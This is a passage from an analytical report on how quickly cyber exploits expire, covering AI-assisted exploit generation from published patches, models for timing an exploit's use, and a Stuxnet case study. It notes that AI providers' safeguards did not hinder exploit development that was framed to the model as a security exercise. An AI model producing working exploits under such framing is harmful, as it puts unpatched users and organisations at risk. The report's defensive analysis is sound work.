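Attacks on the most recent versions needed a true zero-day, a separate flaw that nobody had published, as well as the flaw with a published fix. Epoch reported the zero-day, and Mozilla repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make attacks of this kind harder. Because the experiment combined the two flaws, it doesn't show how far the model would have got in those cases with the published fix alone.

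Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after another $100,000 or so of computing. Ament and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from these failures, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also found that no provider's safeguards interfered with the work, although they had described it to the model as a security exercise.

*Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google uncovered an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits. The idea has therefore spread beyond research laboratories, but the framework's design is little evidence of how well it works on real targets.

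Such tools may not have changed much yet. Rapid7's head of intelligence, Christiaan Beek, told Pogorelec that AI-driven discovery of flaws has exploded but that a matching explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized". Only 8 percent of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described AI as a working part of an operation, and people still chose the targets. The rise in exploited n-days that Google reported doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't show which tools the attackers used.

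### What state-linked attackers use

A state that can turn patches into exploits quickly has less need for secret flaws. Hagen's *Racing the Patch* examines 60 verified campaigns by state-linked and similarly capable groups between January 2024 and July 2025. Attackers got in through zero-days in 8.3 percent of the campaigns and through n-days in 13.3 percent. The most common method, at 40 percent, was social engineering, or tricking people into giving access.

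The zero-day intrusions were also found soonest, after 42 days. Intruders who relied on a network's own administrative tools went undetected longest, for 156 days. This may be because such tools look normal in a network's records, while the disclosure of a zero-day prompts the product's owners to look for signs of it.

However, the percentages work out to only five campaigns with zero-days and eight with n-days, so reclassifying two campaigns would reverse the order. The 42-day figure is also based on only about five intrusions. The sample leaves out undiscovered campaigns, and well-hidden zero-day intrusions could easily be among them. Charrier and colleagues think their count of zero-days in routers and similar equipment is too low because most of these devices can't run the usual detection software, which is also why spies favour them.

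In the attacks that Mandiant, now part of Google, investigated in 2025, however, exploits were the most common way in, ahead of social engineering by phone. Mandiant's cases include attacks by criminals as well as states, so this doesn't contradict Hagen's ranking, but it is a reason not to apply that ranking to attacks in general.

Hagen found that n-days are more common than zero-days, while zero-days were the large majority in Google's figures for 2025. Both can be true because Google counts flaws while Hagen counts campaigns, and a single n-day can be used in dozens of campaigns.

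### Which periods are getting shorter

"The exploit window is shrinking" usually means that time-to-exploit is falling. Coker cites the Zero Day Clock, an online tracker whose estimated average fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026 and is projected to reach one minute in 2027. The projection is hard to take literally, but even the drop to a day means that owners are losing their head start, which helps attackers.

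The period of secrecy may be getting shorter too, at least for products that AI models search heavily, and that does hurt whoever holds the flaw. But there is no good evidence that owners in general are closing the patch gap faster, and they have more to install. The number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attacks aren't obviously being noticed sooner either, since the median time that intruders went undetected in Mandiant's investigations rose in 2025.

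With faster patch diffing, the Harbour exploit would still have worked for months on targets that were slow to patch, but other attackers would have started using it almost at once. In February 2026, for example, the US government warned of a flaw that an AI research agent had found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven. This is a risk for a spy who wants to stay unnoticed in such a system, because the other attackers' more conspicuous activity may prompt the owner to investigate.

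AI developers face a related problem when they use a lead for defence. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes give defenders early access to strong models so that they can repair flaws before attackers find them. But each published fix gives attackers a hint, which makes a flaw easier to find than if they searched from nothing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, but the model could still use Mozilla's fixes. A leading developer that gets many flaws repaired therefore also helps its followers until users install the repairs.

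### How defenders can respond

One response is to update faster. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one, and Chrome also ships weekly. Even weekly updates may be too slow when an exploit takes less than two days to develop. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes out of public code until they are ready to ship them, and spend less time testing fixes in preliminary versions. Hiding only the explanation of a fix doesn't help much. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, but GLM 5.3 didn't need the reports.

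The Windows results show that hiding the code doesn't help for long either, because once a patch ships, attackers can compare the compiled programs from before and after it. Patching quickly is also risky, because a hospital or power company that installs every patch within hours has no time to check whether one will break something. Many medical devices and industrial controllers can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods or by the manufacturer.

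Dick O'Brien, an analyst at Symantec, argues that organisations should measure how quickly they can limit the damage from an attack instead of how quickly they patch. The steps he recommends to Coker include blocking unapproved programs, giving each user and AI agent only the access it needs, and inspecting data before it leaves a device. Symantec sells products for this, but the argument is reasonable because these measures don't depend on knowing which flaw the attacker will use. An organisation can put them in place before anyone has announced a flaw, and they may also stop some zero-days.

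Detecting an attack helps only if someone reacts in time. In September 2026, AI agents carried out much of an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group that helps others fix security flaws. According to Symantec's analysis, detection took 19 minutes, but the response didn't begin for another 19 hours, and containing the attack took nine more hours.

Owners also need to look for intruders who got in before the patch. Mascellino reports that when Citrix fixed two exploited zero-days in its NetScaler products in September 2026, Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, advised customers to check for break-ins before updating. The telephone company in the Harbour example would have avoided more than a year of spying by doing this.

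In the longer run, the best defence may be software with fewer flaws to fix. Xiao and colleagues suggest rewriting critical parts in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, including the kind in Harbour. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI tools to make new code harder to exploit than ever, but only after a risky transition. In Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Bruce Schneier writes that the technology favours defenders if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Browser makers can mostly do this, but the makers of old factory controllers mostly can't.

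## When to use an advantage that will expire

The intelligence agency in the Harbour example had a working exploit by July 2022 but didn't use it until March 2023. Waiting was risky because someone else could have found the flaw. Using the exploit was also risky because it could reveal the flaw, and the break-in at the foreign ministry did eventually lead to the patch.

Strategists disagree about whether perishable weapons make their owners more or less likely to attack. *A Matter of Time* (Smeets, 2018) describes both views. Martin Libicki thinks that owners hold back because they save these weapons for when they need them most, while Andrew Krepinevich thinks that owners will feel pressure to use them before they stop working. Each could be right about different exploits, and *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) has a simple model for telling these exploits apart.

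### The choice between using and waiting

Each year, the holder of an exploit sees what it could gain by using the exploit now, and then either uses it or waits. Axelrod and Iliev describe the choice with six quantities:

- *s*, the stakes, is what the holder would gain by using the exploit this year. The holder knows this year's stakes and how often each level of stakes occurs, but not when the next crisis will come.
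- *T*, the threshold, is the lowest stakes at which the holder will act.
- *G*(*T*) is the average gain in the years when the holder acts.
- *S*, the stealth, is the probability that the exploit still works next year if the holder uses it now.
- *P*, the persistence, is the probability that it still works next year if the holder doesn't use it.
- *w*, the discount factor, is how much a gain next year counts compared with the same gain now. Axelrod and Iliev use 0.9.

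Let *V* be the value of having the exploit. In a year when the stakes reach the threshold, the holder gains *G*(*T*) on average and has a chance *S* of starting next year with a working exploit, which is again worth *V*. That comes to *G*(*T*) + *wSV*. In any other year the holder gains nothing now and keeps the exploit with probability *P*, which is worth *wPV*. Weighting the two by how often they happen gives

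*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*

*V* is on both sides because a holder whose exploit survives the year is back where it started. Moving every term with *V* to the left and dividing gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) *G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) *w*(*P* − *S*)]

The numerator is the average gain per year, including years when the holder does nothing. The denominator is how fast the exploit loses value. The part in parentheses is the loss from the passing of time, and the rest is the extra loss from use.

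### A worked example with a die

Suppose a die decides the stakes each year, so using the exploit gains between 1 and 6 points. An unused exploit has an 80 percent chance of surviving the year and a used one has a 40 percent chance. A holder who acts on a 3 or more will act in four years out of six and gain 4.5 points each time, on average. The exploit is then worth

*V* = (4/6 × 4.5) / [(1 − 0.72) + 4/6 × 0.9 × 0.4] = 3 / 0.52 ≈ 5.77

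This is the best the holder can do. The table gives the value for each threshold and also includes two other exploits. One will almost certainly stop working within a year, and the other is no more likely to stop working if the holder uses it.

| The holder acts on | *P* = 0.8, *S* = 0.4 | *P* = 0.1, *S* = 0.05 | *P* = 0.8, *S* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any roll | 5.47 | **3.66** | **12.50** |
| 2 or more | 5.75 | 3.52 | 11.90 |
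| 3 or more | **5.77** | 3.19 | 10.71 |
| 4 or more | 5.43 | 2.68 | 8.93 |
| 5 or more | 4.58 | 1.98 | 6.55 |
| 6 only | 2.94 | 1.09 | 3.57 |

Waiting for a 6 is a poor plan for all three exploits. With *P* = 0.8, the exploit has a 50 percent chance of failing before the first 6 comes up. A holder who acts on a 3 or more has a 91 percent chance of using it at least once.

The best threshold follows from comparing the two choices directly. Using the exploit is worth *s* + *wSV* and waiting is worth *wPV*, so the holder should act whenever

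*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The right-hand side is what the holder can expect to lose by using the exploit, which is the drop in the chance of having it next year multiplied by what it would be worth then. In the first column this is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08. Acting on a roll of 2 therefore loses the holder only about 0.08 on average.

High persistence (*P*) is a reason to wait, because the holder risks losing an exploit that would probably have lasted. High stealth (*S*) weakens that reason, because the exploit is more likely to survive being used. If *S* equals *P*, using the exploit doesn't make it any more likely to expire, so the holder should act every year. Spying often has high stealth, which may explain why spies don't wait for a crisis. Axelrod and Iliev suggest this as one reason for China's constant cyber-espionage at moderate stakes, since some targets take years to notice.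 Another possible reason is that the Chinese expected their exploits to expire soon anyway.

Waiting also makes more sense when the stakes vary widely from year to year. A criminal selling stolen card numbers has no reason to wait, because one year is much like the next. In international politics, a few events matter far more than the rest. If five faces of the die are worth 1 point and the sixth is worth 100, the exploit is worth 49 points to a holder who waits for the sixth and 27 to one who acts every year. The patient holder still has an even chance of never using it. Defenders can't infer much from a quiet year, since an adversary may be saving its best exploits for a war.

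Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing is a trade embargo. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which supplied 97 percent of the world's rare-earth exports, halted them, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China should have waited for higher stakes, because its hold on the market would have lasted for years if unused and wouldn't work the same way twice.

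"Timing of Cyber Conflict" seems to underestimate the stealth of China's control over rare-earth exports, meaning the chance that it would still work after being used once. China cut off exports to Japan in 2010. When it restricted exports again in 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, foreign manufacturers still ran short. The vulnerability had been widely known for 15 years, but new mines and refineries take a long time to build.

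### Putting real numbers in

As a benchmark for stealth, Axelrod and Iliev use Bilge and Dumitras's finding that the average zero-day attack lasts 312 days. If the risk of discovery is constant, a used exploit has a 31 percent chance of lasting a year. For persistence (*P*), they cite a study in which only 3 to 5 percent of browser flaws were rediscovered in three years, and conclude that *P* is close to 1. That is probably too high for a stockpiled flaw, which stays unfixed and open to rediscovery. RAND's data imply a yearly loss of 13.5 percent, or *P* ≈ 0.87.

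With *P* = 0.87 and *S* = 0.31, the best policy in the die game is again to act on a 3 or more, and the exploit is worth 5.42. This is only a rough check because *P* and *S* come from different collections of flaws. If searching with AI models raised the yearly loss to 30 percent and stealth stayed the same, the holder should also act on a 2. Axelrod and Iliev similarly predicted that as the market for zero-days grows, more searching will lead to more rediscovery, so holders should use their exploits sooner and pay less for them.

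A holder can get these probabilities quite wrong without losing much. Axelrod and Iliev calculate values for persistence from 0.1 to 1, with stealth always half of persistence. Someone who ignored both probabilities and always acted on a 3 or more would get within 13 percent of the best possible value in every case.

It is much harder to estimate how much is at stake. Axelrod and Iliev say that decision-makers most need better ways to estimate gains and losses. The holder may not even know whether the exploit will work. Hall (2017), in *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability*, describes an argument by Hichkad and Bowie that owners can't test secret weapons realistically without risking the secret. Hall adds that a rich state can build a fairly faithful copy of the target and test on that.

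### What the die game leaves out

Axelrod and Iliev's model treats the stakes in each period as independent, like rolls of a die, though they accept that the stakes may depend on what came before, especially over very short periods. Political crises build up and fade, so if tension is rising this month, next month's stakes will probably be higher, and a holder who knows that has an added reason to wait. A deadline is a reason to act sooner. Sabotaging a nuclear programme, as Stuxnet did to Iran's, is worth much less once the country has the bomb.

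The model also has only one player, and rivals affect it only by making the exploit more likely to expire. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) describes a simulated conflict between two players that begins when a software flaw becomes public. The flaw is the one used by EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the NSA. If the second player probably has no working exploit, the first should hold back, because an attack could show the second how to build one and use it in return. Once the second player probably has an exploit, holding back no longer protects the first much, so the first should attack.

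The first player therefore has to guess what the second player has. For this flaw, the paper's forecasting method put the chance of a working exploit at 94 percent on the day of disclosure. In the simulation, the exploit came out 31 days later. A player who trusted the forecast would have had reason to attack well before then.

Retaliation raises the threshold even if the victim can't copy anything. If every use of the exploit in the table's first column provokes a response that takes 2 points from the holder, the threshold rises to 4 and the exploit's value falls from 5.77 to 3.26.

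The holder's own exposure has the opposite effect. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* notes that the US Cyber Command is responsible for both defending American networks and attacking enemies, and it models players who do both. While such an organisation keeps a flaw secret, its own country's computers remain vulnerable too. If the holder loses 1 point a year from this exposure until the flaw is fixed, and there is no retaliation, it should act on a 2.

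Finally, the exploit in the model never improves. If what the holder can do with it instead grew by 25 percent a year, that growth would exactly offset a 20 percent yearly risk of losing it, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The best policy would then be to wait for a 4, the same as for an exploit that expires only if someone uses it.

The holder of an expiring advantage should be more willing to use it early if it can easily replace what it loses. *Cyber Warfare* treats a cyberweapon as a modular system whose main element is a network of computers that the attacker already controls. If the victim patches one flaw and the rest of the system survives, the attacker has lost one part and can look for another. The attacker's loss from using a single exploit is then closer to the effort of replacing it than to the value of everything the system can do.

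### An alternative model with losses

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that Axelrod and Iliev never define "stakes" properly. They argue that every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised government. They also object that the model has no explicit term for the consequences of a victim finding out. For example, relations between Germany and the United States suffered when Germany discovered the alleged American tapping of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. A model that leaves out such losses may encourage states to attack early and often.

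Paulson and Griffin drop the threshold and ask directly for the best time, τ, to deploy the weapon. Its value is

*V*(τ) = (*wP*)<sup>τ</sup> *G*(τ) + Σ<sub>*t*>τ</sub> *w*<sup>*t*</sup> { E[*G*(*t*)] *S*<sup>*t*−τ</sup> + E[*L*(*t*)] (1 − *S*<sup>*t*−τ</sup>) }

The first term is the gain at the moment of use, reduced for the delay and for the chance that the weapon stops working first. The sum covers every later period. With probability *S*<sup>*t*−τ</sup> the weapon still works and brings an expected gain E[*G*(*t*)]. Otherwise the holder suffers an expected loss E[*L*(*t*)], which is negative.

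Paulson and Griffin prove that if gains and losses are constant or fade steadily, the holder should use the weapon either immediately or never. Suppose the holder gains 5 points a year while the weapon works and loses 2 points a year after it fails, with *w* = 0.9. If *S* = 0.8, immediate use is worth 5 points. If *S* = 0.4, it is worth about −9 because the losses start sooner, so the holder should never use the weapon. Under Axelrod and Iliev's model with constant stakes, the holder should use it immediately in both cases.

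The equation mistakenly multiplies only the first gain by *P*<sup>τ</sup>, the chance that the weapon survives until its use, so a weapon that stopped working before it was used would still bring later gains and losses. The rule still holds when this is corrected. If *P*<sup>τ</sup> multiplies everything and gains and losses are constant, each year of waiting shrinks the whole result by the same factor. It is then best to use the weapon today if the result is positive, and never to use it if the result is negative.

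"Now or never" applies only if no better opportunity comes along later. Paulson and Griffin also simulated 10,000 paths over 10 periods in which the gain moved up or down at random by a fixed step each period. The best time to act was usually the last period with steps of 5 points, and usually around the first with steps of 50. They conclude that variable gains favour early use.

That conclusion is doubtful, because they picked the best moment on each path after seeing the whole path, which no real holder can do. Their results are also mixed. With the settings they chose for Stuxnet, larger steps made later use more attractive.

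Smeets instead suggests treating a cyberweapon like an American option, a financial contract that lets its owner buy or sell something at a fixed price at any time before a set date. The value of using the weapon would drift at random and sometimes crash when somebody else used it. This model would represent changing stakes better than a die does, and the holder would have to decide without knowing the future. Smeets mentions the idea in a note and doesn't develop it.

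Neither model has had a real test. Axelrod and Iliev find that the attackers' quick action in both Stuxnet and Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco fits their model, but they infer partly from that haste that the stakes were high. Paulson and Griffin similarly infer that Iran "must have perceived" very large gains. The two versions of their model give conflicting results for Chinese espionage, because immediate use is always best if gains are constant but almost never if gains change slightly at random. The models can help show which facts would favour waiting, but they can't establish that a government timed an attack well.

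### Why some cyberweapons expire sooner than others

Stealth and persistence are givens in the models. Smeets asks where they come from, and calls cyberweapons "transitory" because they can do harm only for a limited time. The term describes the weapon, not its effects, which may be permanent. Other weapons age too, but more slowly. The newest American nuclear weapons were about 25 years old when the article appeared.

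Hall argues that an attacker can reuse a transitory weapon against the same target or others until a patch is in place. Attackers can prolong this period by erasing their tracks or changing the code so that antivirus programs don't recognise it.

Smeets develops six propositions about why some cyberweapons last longer than others. A weapon's lifespan depends on three technical features: the type of flaw, how the attacker reaches it, and the *payload*, the part of the weapon that does the spying or damage. It also depends on the characteristics of the attacker and the defender.

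Hardware flaws can be hard to find because makers test whether a chip does what it should but can't check for everything else it might do. On access, Smeets quotes the hacker known as the Grugq, who joked that a zero-day gives a man access for a day but learning to phish gives him access for life. Phishing means tricking people with fake messages, and patching software doesn't stop people from being fooled by them.

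The payload affects how soon the victim notices the attack. According to Hall's account of the article, victims notice a payload that takes down a whole system much sooner than one that copies files. The number of targets also matters because each extra victim is another chance of discovery, although the weapon will keep working against targets that never install the patch.

The same flaw can stay useful much longer for one attacker than for another. Smeets cites the Grugq, who explained that he didn't sell exploits to Russian criminals because they use them so crudely that the exploits soon stop working. By contrast, the Equation Group, a team of hackers with ties to the NSA, stayed hidden for 14 years. Its tools could delete themselves, so nobody knows exactly how many victims it had.

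Defenders differ just as much. Axelrod and Iliev note that an exploit has less stealth against a well-protected target and less persistence against one that installs patches promptly, so an exploit has no single *S* or *P*. The Harbour agency could have tried its exploit on a careless target first, but if that target had noticed and reported the flaw, the careful ones would have got the patch too.

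Smeets concludes that the short life of cyberweapons benefits great powers, and that states must fund them differently from conventional weapons because they can't buy an arsenal once and store it for decades. Smeets (2018), in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, adds that upkeep is especially expensive for weapons aimed at an enemy's armed forces. To respond wherever the enemy mobilises, a state needs a weapon for each of several possible conflicts and has to keep them all working. But it could use the same weapon against a power grid or water system wherever the fighting started.

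The short life of an exploit may also explain why states use computers to spy far more often than to destroy. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an agency that quietly copies email can expect to do it again next year, while one that wipes a ministry's disks has probably used up the exploit that let it in.

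## Stuxnet: a secret attack that delayed Iran's nuclear programme

Stuxnet was a computer program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz until outsiders discovered it in 2010. Investigative reporters traced it to the United States and Israel. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas to separate the kind needed for reactors and bombs. A centrifuge can break if its speed changes too sharply.

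*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts the decision to launch the cyberattack, relying largely on the journalists David Sanger and Kim Zetter. Israel was pressing for a strike on Natanz. President George W. Bush could support one, or keep negotiating and risk Iran using the time to expand its nuclear programme. Bush reportedly asked for a third option, and US Strategic Command suggested the cyber operation that became known as Olympic Games.

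### How the attack worked

The control computers at Natanz weren't connected to the internet, so someone had to carry the program in. According to Hot Air's *How a mole got the Stuxnet virus into Iran's nuclear computers* (2019), which summarises reporting by Zetter and Huib Modderkolk, the CIA asked Dutch intelligence for help in 2004. The Dutch took three years to recruit an engineer, who brought in an infected USB stick. Staff may have unknowingly carried in later versions.

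An early version was active by late 2007. It secretly closed valves in 6 of the 18 cascades (groups of 164 linked centrifuges) in one section of the plant, as the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) explains. This could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. This version spread only through the files engineers used to program the plant's Siemens controllers.

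Later versions attacked the motors and spread much more freely. They used four zero-days, which Axelrod and Iliev group by three purposes: loading the program from a USB stick, spreading it between machines that shared a printer, and gaining full control of each machine. At RAND's loss rate of 13.5 percent a year, the chance of keeping all four for a year was 56 percent. Stuxnet also used flaws that were already public and that Iran hadn't patched.

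*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes the best-understood attack sequence. The centrifuges normally ran at up to 1,064 turns a second. For 15 minutes, Stuxnet set the motors to speed up towards 1,410, about the most the aluminium rotors could withstand. After 27 days, it spent 50 minutes slowing them towards 2 turns a second, then restored the normal speed. It repeated the sequence after another 27 days. Meanwhile, it turned off the warnings and showed the operators old readings from normal operation.

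The motors probably never reached 1,410 turns a second. They sped up by about 0.35 turns a second every second, so a machine that started at 1,064 would have reached about 1,381 after 15 minutes. That speed could still have broken the machine, because vibration can destroy a rotor at certain speeds below its limit.

Axelrod and Iliev say that Stuxnet went undetected for 17 months. The sabotage stayed secret for about two and a half years, counting from the valve attack. Then the code spread from Natanz to more than 100,000 machines in and outside Iran, and a Belarusian security company identified it in 2010. The versions that spread most easily were also the most likely to reach someone who would investigate them.

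### How much damage it did

The figure of 1,000 centrifuges comes from inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran had to show its broken machines to the inspectors before removing them, and the agency had cameras outside the centrifuge halls. Zetter (2011) reports that Iran normally replaced up to 10 percent of its centrifuges a year, or about 800 of the 8,700 then installed. Albright and colleagues estimate that it replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010. It would normally have replaced about 200 in three months.

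Axelrod and Iliev say Stuxnet damaged 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges, or a fifth, while Albright and colleagues put the share at just over a tenth. The total of 5,000 probably counts only the centrifuges that were running.

Stuxnet probably caused most of the unusual centrifuge breakage, though nobody outside Iran can prove it. The code contains a number almost identical to the centrifuges' normal speed, and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that enemy software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". But Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a detailed study of the code, says there is no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and Albright and colleagues couldn't confirm that Natanz used the motor equipment it looked for. Bad parts could also have caused the breakage, although they wouldn't explain why the machines had run well for months before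 failing.

The attackers could have tried to destroy far more, but they used a very powerful exploit only to make the plant work badly. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), a published exchange of letters, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that the need for secrecy limited what they could attempt. The attack depended on Iran not looking for sabotage, which it would have done if the plant had broken down all at once.

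### How long the delay was

Axelrod and Iliev put the delay at about six months and say that Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two. Broken machines alone can't easily explain the difference. Losing a fifth of the plant for two months reduces output by as much as losing all of it for 12 days. Most of a six-month delay would have to come from other causes, such as engineers looking for faults that weren't there, or a slower expansion of the plant. Some of this did happen. In the most damaged section, the number of cascades enriching uranium had already fallen from 12 in June 2009 to 6 in November, before the worst breakage.

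Another estimate, from Lewis (2020), puts the delay at a year and a half to two years. But Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and argues that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities* reports two reasons: the attack revealed weaknesses that Iran might not otherwise have noticed, and Iran went on increasing its nuclear potential while the rest of the world thought the programme had suffered a setback.

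Production figures partly support the sceptics. The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won't Work. Here's Why* reports that monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose from 80 to 120 kilograms, and that the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Six months of production at the higher rate is 720 kilograms, less than a tenth of the 2013 stockpile. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) quotes a draft report by Albright's institute, which found that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but didn't "even delay the continued buildup of low-enriched uranium".

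Output might have risen faster without the attack, though, so the increase doesn't prove that the attack had no effect. Albright and colleagues note that the plant was producing far less than its designers had intended. But it had also performed poorly before the worst breakage, so Stuxnet can't account for the whole shortfall.

### Whether the delay mattered

According to the account of the Dutch operation, the attackers' stated aim was to gain time for sanctions and diplomacy. Iran agreed to freeze parts of its programme in November 2013 and signed a full nuclear agreement in 2015. The Christian Science Monitor's *The troubling Stuxnet effect* argues that Stuxnet probably delayed enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach that agreement, but that it didn't push either side into negotiating.

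This is plausible only under certain assumptions. If Stuxnet set the programme back by six months, Iran would otherwise have reached its November 2013 position in May 2013. The delay mattered to the negotiations if another six months of progress would have brought Iran so close to a bomb that it would have refused a deal or Israel would have attacked. If not, the diplomats would have had enough time anyway. A two-year delay would make the argument much stronger, which is one reason the disagreement over its length matters.

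Lindsay was at first sceptical about the operation, arguing in "Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare" (2013) that it undermines the popular idea of cyberweapons as a cheap way for weak countries to hurt strong ones. The attack was so complicated that only strong states could have managed it, and it gave them only a marginal advantage. The Cato Institute quotes Lindsay's verdict that the attack produced at best "a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself".

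Lindsay now treats Stuxnet as secret diplomacy instead of warfare in *Age of Deception* (Lindsay, 2025). Healey (2026) finds this part convincing in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, a largely critical review of the book. Lindsay argues that the United States used the operation to dissuade Israel from starting a war and to encourage Iran to negotiate. If so, the number of broken centrifuges matters less than whether Israel's leaders believed the operation was working. However, nobody can verify that Israel would otherwise have started a war, and the claim about encouraging Iran to negotiate conflicts with the Monitor's view.

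The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Stuxnet could have had little effect on Iran's uranium stockpile and still have been useful, if a few months without an Israeli airstrike mattered a great deal. But any such benefit came from how the two governments used the time.

### Natanz after Stuxnet

Iran repaired the plant and kept enriching uranium, and further attacks followed. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes an explosion and fire in July 2020 that destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz. Another explosion in April 2021 caused a blackout and damaged centrifuges. By then most of the diplomatic gain was also gone, because the United States had left the nuclear agreement in 2018 and Iran had expanded enrichment again.

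Fifteen years after Stuxnet, its makers, Israel and the United States, still thought they needed to bomb Iran's nuclear sites, and did so for 12 days in June 2025. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Even the 2025 bombing hasn't settled the matter. The day before it began, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the attack started. In June 2026, during talks to end a later war, the agency's head signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said this would happen only after a final deal, as Scripps News' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports. In November 2026, Iran still hadn't let inspectors return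 to any of the sites bombed in 2025, and the agency still didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

The bombing in 2025 shows that the physical damage from Stuxnet was not a lasting gain. Iran kept its engineers and its ability to build centrifuges, so it could replace what it lost. The delay may still have been useful in 2010, since nobody expected a delay of a few months to hold Iran back for 15 years.

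### What exposure cost the attackers

Once researchers had the code, the attackers lost all four zero-days and the secrecy of their methods. Companies published patches and detailed analyses, which, as Lindsay points out, gave Iran expert help for free. Other governments and criminals could read the analyses too. They couldn't simply reuse the part that broke centrifuges, since it looked for particular equipment, but they could learn how to attack an industrial plant while showing its operators false readings.

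Axelrod and Iliev count the precedent as another drawback, because the United States had broken a taboo against using cyberattacks for industrial sabotage. They think the planners may have given this too little weight, because the planners probably didn't expect the code to escape. But James Lewis (2012) argues in *In Defense of Stuxnet* that armed forces had been carrying out cyberattacks since the 1990s. Exposure did benefit the attackers' own countries by making the operators of power stations and factories start to take such threats seriously.

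Iran then made its own cyberattacks a priority. In 2012 it attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco with a program that erased data and spread to about 30,000 workstations. The program didn't reach the oil production equipment, which was on separate networks. Aramco noticed the attack at once and finished cleaning up within four days, according to Axelrod and Iliev. Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, nevertheless called the attack the most destructive cyberattack on a private company up to that time.

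Axelrod and Iliev infer from mistakes in the program that Iran was in a hurry, and suggest that it wanted to show it wasn't passive. That fits with retaliation for Stuxnet. Iran might well have developed such weapons anyway, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole attack to Stuxnet. To the extent that Stuxnet did lead to the attack, it harmed a Saudi company, and the planners in Washington and Israel may have found that easier to overlook than harm to their own countries.

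### What the attack needed besides exploits

The exploits got Stuxnet onto computers, but to break centrifuges without anyone noticing, its makers also had to know which controllers Natanz used, how they were connected to the motors, and what speeds the rotors could survive. Albright and colleagues note that the IAEA inspected the plant regularly but didn't know what type of motor equipment it contained, though the attackers apparently did. The attackers also needed a way into the building and, by Aanonsen's account, years of planning and simulation.

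All this was expensive. Lindsay cites a report that the Bush administration authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet was only part of that, but the sum doesn't include the agencies, experts and equipment the two countries already had. Even at a million dollars each, the four zero-days would have cost little more than 1 percent of the $300 million.

This is a reason to doubt that a short AI lead would produce a sudden, crippling attack. A model that finds flaws faster than any rival's would have saved Stuxnet's makers some work, but finding flaws was not what took them years. American AI models lead Chinese ones by seven months, and recruiting the engineer alone took about five times as long. Stuxnet was also aimed at one plant, whereas a strike on everything an enemy could use to hit back would need the same kind of knowledge about hundreds of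 systems.

AI could also shorten other parts of the preparation. It might use stolen documents to work out how a plant is wired, or build a simulation of the plant in days. Lindsay argues that success depends more on political circumstances than on sophisticated technology, and so doubts that AI will change the basic pattern. Healey thinks this is too confident, and notes that AI is already transforming how flaws are discovered. Still, a better model doesn't make an engineer trust a foreign spy sooner, or make an enemy install the equipment that an attack requires.

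A state can do the slow preparation before it has a lead. If it already has an insider, a map of the control system and a tested way of breaking that system, it may lack only an exploit, and a lead of a few weeks could be long enough.

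## EternalBlue: a stockpiled exploit that was stolen and turned on others

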